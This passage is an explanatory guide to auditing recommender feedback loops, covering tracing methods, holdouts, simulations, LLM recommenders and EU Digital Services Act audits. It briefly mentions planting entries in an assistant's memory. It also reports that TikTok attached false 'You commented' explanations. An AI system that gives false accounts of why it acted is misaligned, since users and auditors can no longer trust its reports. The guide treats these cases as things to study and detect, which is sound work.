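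The arrival route can understate the recommender's influence. A customer may see a tent in the feed, ignore it, and search for it by name the next day. The log will correctly record a search, but the recommender may have prompted it. The auditor can count searches for items the user had recently seen in the feed, and report the recommender's share with and without these searches included.

Networks of false accounts can also fake behaviour by planting clicks, much as companies plant entries in an assistant's memory. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes how such networks helped TikTok's recommender raise the profile of a once-marginal candidate in Romania in 2024. An operator that later removes false accounts should record which clicks came from them, since older versions of the model may have learned from those clicks.

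### Tracing one recommendation

Suppose the shop recommends a camping stove to a customer. An auditor can trace the recommendation as follows:

1. Find the exposure record, and note the model version and the candidate set.
2. Retrieve the *features*, the input values from which the model calculated its score, such as "viewed 12 camping products this month". Use the saved values, because recalculated ones may include later behaviour.
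3. Trace each behavioural feature to the events behind it, and each event to the exposure, search or link that led to it.
4. Recalculate the features without the events that followed recommendations, score the candidates again, and see where the stove ranks.
5. Find the training data for that model version, and list the examples that involve the customer, the stove or similar products.

For example, suppose the customer's features are computed from 40 events, of which 26 followed recommendations, 10 followed searches and 4 came from direct links. The share that followed recommendations is 26/40, or 65%. If two of the searches were for products that the feed had just shown, counting them gives an upper figure of 28/40, or 70%. This range measures how much of the customer's history passed through the recommender, but the recommender may have caused fewer of those events, because the customer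 might have found some of the products anyway.

Step 4 is a replay, so it can establish whether those events changed the ranking. But it does not change the model, which may have learned from similar events involving thousands of other customers.

The list from step 5 contains examples that could have influenced the model. Finding out which ones did requires retraining the model without them. Leaving out one customer's clicks will rarely make a visible difference, so it is more useful to leave out a whole group, such as every click on the stove that followed a recommendation. Retraining a large platform's model may cost too much. Retraining a smaller copy is cheaper, but any conclusion about the full model is then an inferred link.

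### Holdouts, test accounts, donated data and simulations

Tracing explains one recommendation. To measure the loop's effect on many people, auditors have four main methods:

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised holdout | How the recommender changes what people do | The operator has to run it |
| Test accounts | How the recommender responds to known behaviour | The behaviour is artificial |
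| Donated user data | What real people did | Volunteers may be unusual, and exposures are often missing |
| Simulation | How a loop might develop over a long period | The results depend on assumptions about users |

In a randomised holdout, the operator picks some users or slots at random and replaces their usual recommendations with something else, such as a random selection or the newest items. Because the assignment is random, a difference in behaviour between the groups larger than chance would explain is good evidence that the recommender caused it.

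Holdouts can need a lot of data. The shop would need about 2,400 random exposures of each product to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 10.7% and 8.3%. A holdout of users also understates the loop's full effect, because the people in it still see reviews, prices and sales rankings shaped by everyone else's recommendations.

Published experiments report different effects of recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues cite Holtz and colleagues (2020) as evidence that recommendations reduce the variety of what people listen to. They also cite a large experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no short-term effect on political attitudes. These results are compatible, because a recommender could narrow someone's listening without changing their politics. The experiments tend to be short, while a feedback loop may take years to develop.

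The auditor knows everything each test account has done. To test whether watching videos on a topic leads the system to recommend more of them, the auditor can create several identical accounts, have half of them watch every video on the topic to the end, and have the others skip those videos. The auditor should also compare the accounts within each half, because their feeds can differ for no obvious reason.

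Test accounts can also expose false explanations. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok attached the label "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Such labels are declared links, and in these cases the declared input, the user's comments, did not exist. The feature had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper, so auditors should save screenshots and raw responses during the audit.

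One dataset that Barlacchi and colleagues used contains purchase histories donated by 5,027 Amazon customers in the United States. After the researchers excluded people who didn't buy regularly, 1,021 remained. The histories record what people bought but not what Amazon showed them, so an auditor can't use them alone to tell which purchases followed recommendations. Donors would also have to share what they were shown, for example through a browser extension that saves each page as they see it.

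The researchers started a simulation from the histories. At each choice, a simulated user either picks from the recommender's list or chooses independently. The probability of using the list is the *adoption rate*. The recommender retrains on these choices at regular intervals.

A few months earlier, the same group (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* that the loop made each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on a few popular products. In the 2026 paper, they call the gain in individual diversity illusory. It appears when someone compares the final results of simulations with different adoption rates, but when they held the adoption rate fixed and followed the simulation over time, individual diversity fell with every recommender they tested. An auditor who compares heavy and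 light users of a recommender on a single date could make the same mistake.

The simulation also makes a strong assumption about independent choices, drawing 40% of the options from items popular with everyone, 40% from the user's own past favourites and only 20% from items new to that user. People who choose this way might become less adventurous even without a recommender, so an auditor should ask for a run with the adoption rate set to zero.

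### Recommenders built on language models

When a language model makes the recommendations, the harness usually puts the person's past behaviour into the prompt, so an auditor can treat it much like an agent's notes.

*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated this loop with data on films, books and local businesses. After each of five periods, the simulation added the system's recommendations to users' histories, as if people had accepted all of them, and retrained the system. The paper then identified which item in each user's history received the most *attention*, a measure of how heavily the model weights each part of its input. For 86% to 92% of users in a recommender called A-LLMRec, that item was one the system had added.

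When half of the added items were users' real choices, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. On the film data, when every added item was a recommendation, the share of relevant items that A-LLMRec found fell by up to 6.19% over the five periods, but it rose by 23.74% when half were real choices. This suggests a steady supply of independent choices by users can keep a recommender useful.

The attention figures are weaker evidence that the model prefers its own recommendations. Park and colleagues don't compare them with the proportion of added items in the prompts. If most items in a prompt came from the system, the item with the most attention usually would too, even without a preference. The figures dropped when they halved the number of added recommendations, which fits that explanation. High attention also doesn't prove that an item changed the result. Showing that would take a replay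 without the item. Park and colleagues describe the version with no real choices as a stress test, not a realistic deployment.

Invented user profiles may be a more practical concern. Another recommender in the study used GPT-4o to infer facts about people from the films they had watched. GPT-4o got their occupation wrong 93% of the time, their age 74% and their gender 25%. It labelled many users "film critic", an occupation that doesn't exist in the dataset. Retraining didn't correct the errors, and the error rate for occupation stayed above 93%. An auditor should count these profiles as self-produced text, and the operator should store them separately from anything users have said about themselves.

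Some newer systems generate a code for the next item instead of scoring a list of candidates. Logs for these systems should include each generated code and its probability. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers evaluated such systems mainly on accuracy and efficiency, and did not study how feedback loops affect the diversity of recommendations.

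The data in *EchoTrace* and in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues ends in 2020 or earlier, so neither can show what happens in a catalogue full of AI-written items. If a shop's own model writes product descriptions, the descriptions, the customer profiles and the clicks may all depend on the system's earlier output. The operator should record whether a person or a model wrote each description, so that the auditor can compare click rates for human-written and AI-written descriptions of similar products shown in the same positions. If the AI-written ones are shown more often but get no more clicks per showing, the recommender may be favouring machine-written text for its style.

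### What the Digital Services Act gives an auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Four of its articles are useful for auditing recommenders:

| Article | What it requires | How an auditor can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | A plain description of the recommender's main parameters, and accessible controls for choosing between its options | As a list of claimed inputs to check |
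| 37 | An independent audit every year, at the platform's expense | To obtain logs, code and training records |
| 38 | At least one recommender option that doesn't rely on profiling | To compare recommendations with and without personal behaviour |
| 40 | Access to data for regulators and vetted researchers | To investigate from outside the platform |

Article 37 gives the best access. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains that platforms must give their auditors all relevant data, including data about algorithms. The detailed audit rules also require auditors to test algorithmic systems if they have reasonable doubts about compliance. But none of the four articles lists what an exposure log must contain, so a platform may not have saved the probabilities that an auditor has the right to see.

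The comparison under Article 38 works only if the option without profiling stays on. Holznagel reports complaints that Facebook's doesn't stay on, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) has filed a complaint that YouTube's is hard to find. An auditor should confirm the setting at the start and end of every test session.

Detailed rules under Article 40 took effect on 29 October 2025, and qualified researchers can now request data that was previously unavailable, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who helped with a pilot programme, warns that significant barriers remain in practice. Researchers should request exposures and their probabilities, because clicks alone would reproduce the shop's misleading ratio of three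 to one.

### What published audits found about recommender inputs

The first audits, published in late 2024, differed widely in how they tested recommenders. In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) considers YouTube's audit the most robust because the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings. For Facebook, EY seems to have relied mostly on documents and a sample of changes. X's auditor lacked the resources to carry out its planned tests.

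EY also compared YouTube's code and model documentation with its public list of main parameters and found that they matched. This is evidence that the list is accurate, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour behind those parameters came from earlier recommendations. EY expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn.

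KPMG reported that it couldn't obtain enough evidence about all the changes to TikTok's recommenders to determine whether users' choices had worked properly throughout the audit period. Without a complete history of model versions, an auditor can't match old recommendations to the systems that made them. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties, so a positive conclusion may mean only that the auditor disclosed less.

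In the second round, EY recommended that Google Maps name "recency" as a main parameter of its community feed, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025). Google had described it only as part of "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities". The vaguer wording could lead an auditor to attribute an item to the user's behaviour when the recommender selected it because it was new.

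Audit results improved overall in that round, with negative opinions falling from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG (2026), which is TikTok's auditor. This doesn't necessarily mean that platforms improved. After FTI Consulting criticised X's assessment of its recommender's risks, X hired another auditor, BDO. BDO then gave no conclusion on the obligations that the Commission was investigating, as Albert (2025) explains in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

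The Commission has examined the loop more directly than the auditors have. In preliminary findings from 2026, described in Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, it said that TikTok's feed recommends videos similar to those users watch and like, including videos about weight loss and body image. It also found that the feed prioritizes viewing time over users' requests to see less of something. As one remedy, it suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal.

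An auditor with access to TikTok's logs could estimate the immediate effect of that remedy by rescoring saved candidate sets without viewing time and counting how many recommendations change. Measuring the longer-term effect would require a randomised holdout, because people shown different videos would behave differently, and the next version of the system would learn from that behaviour.
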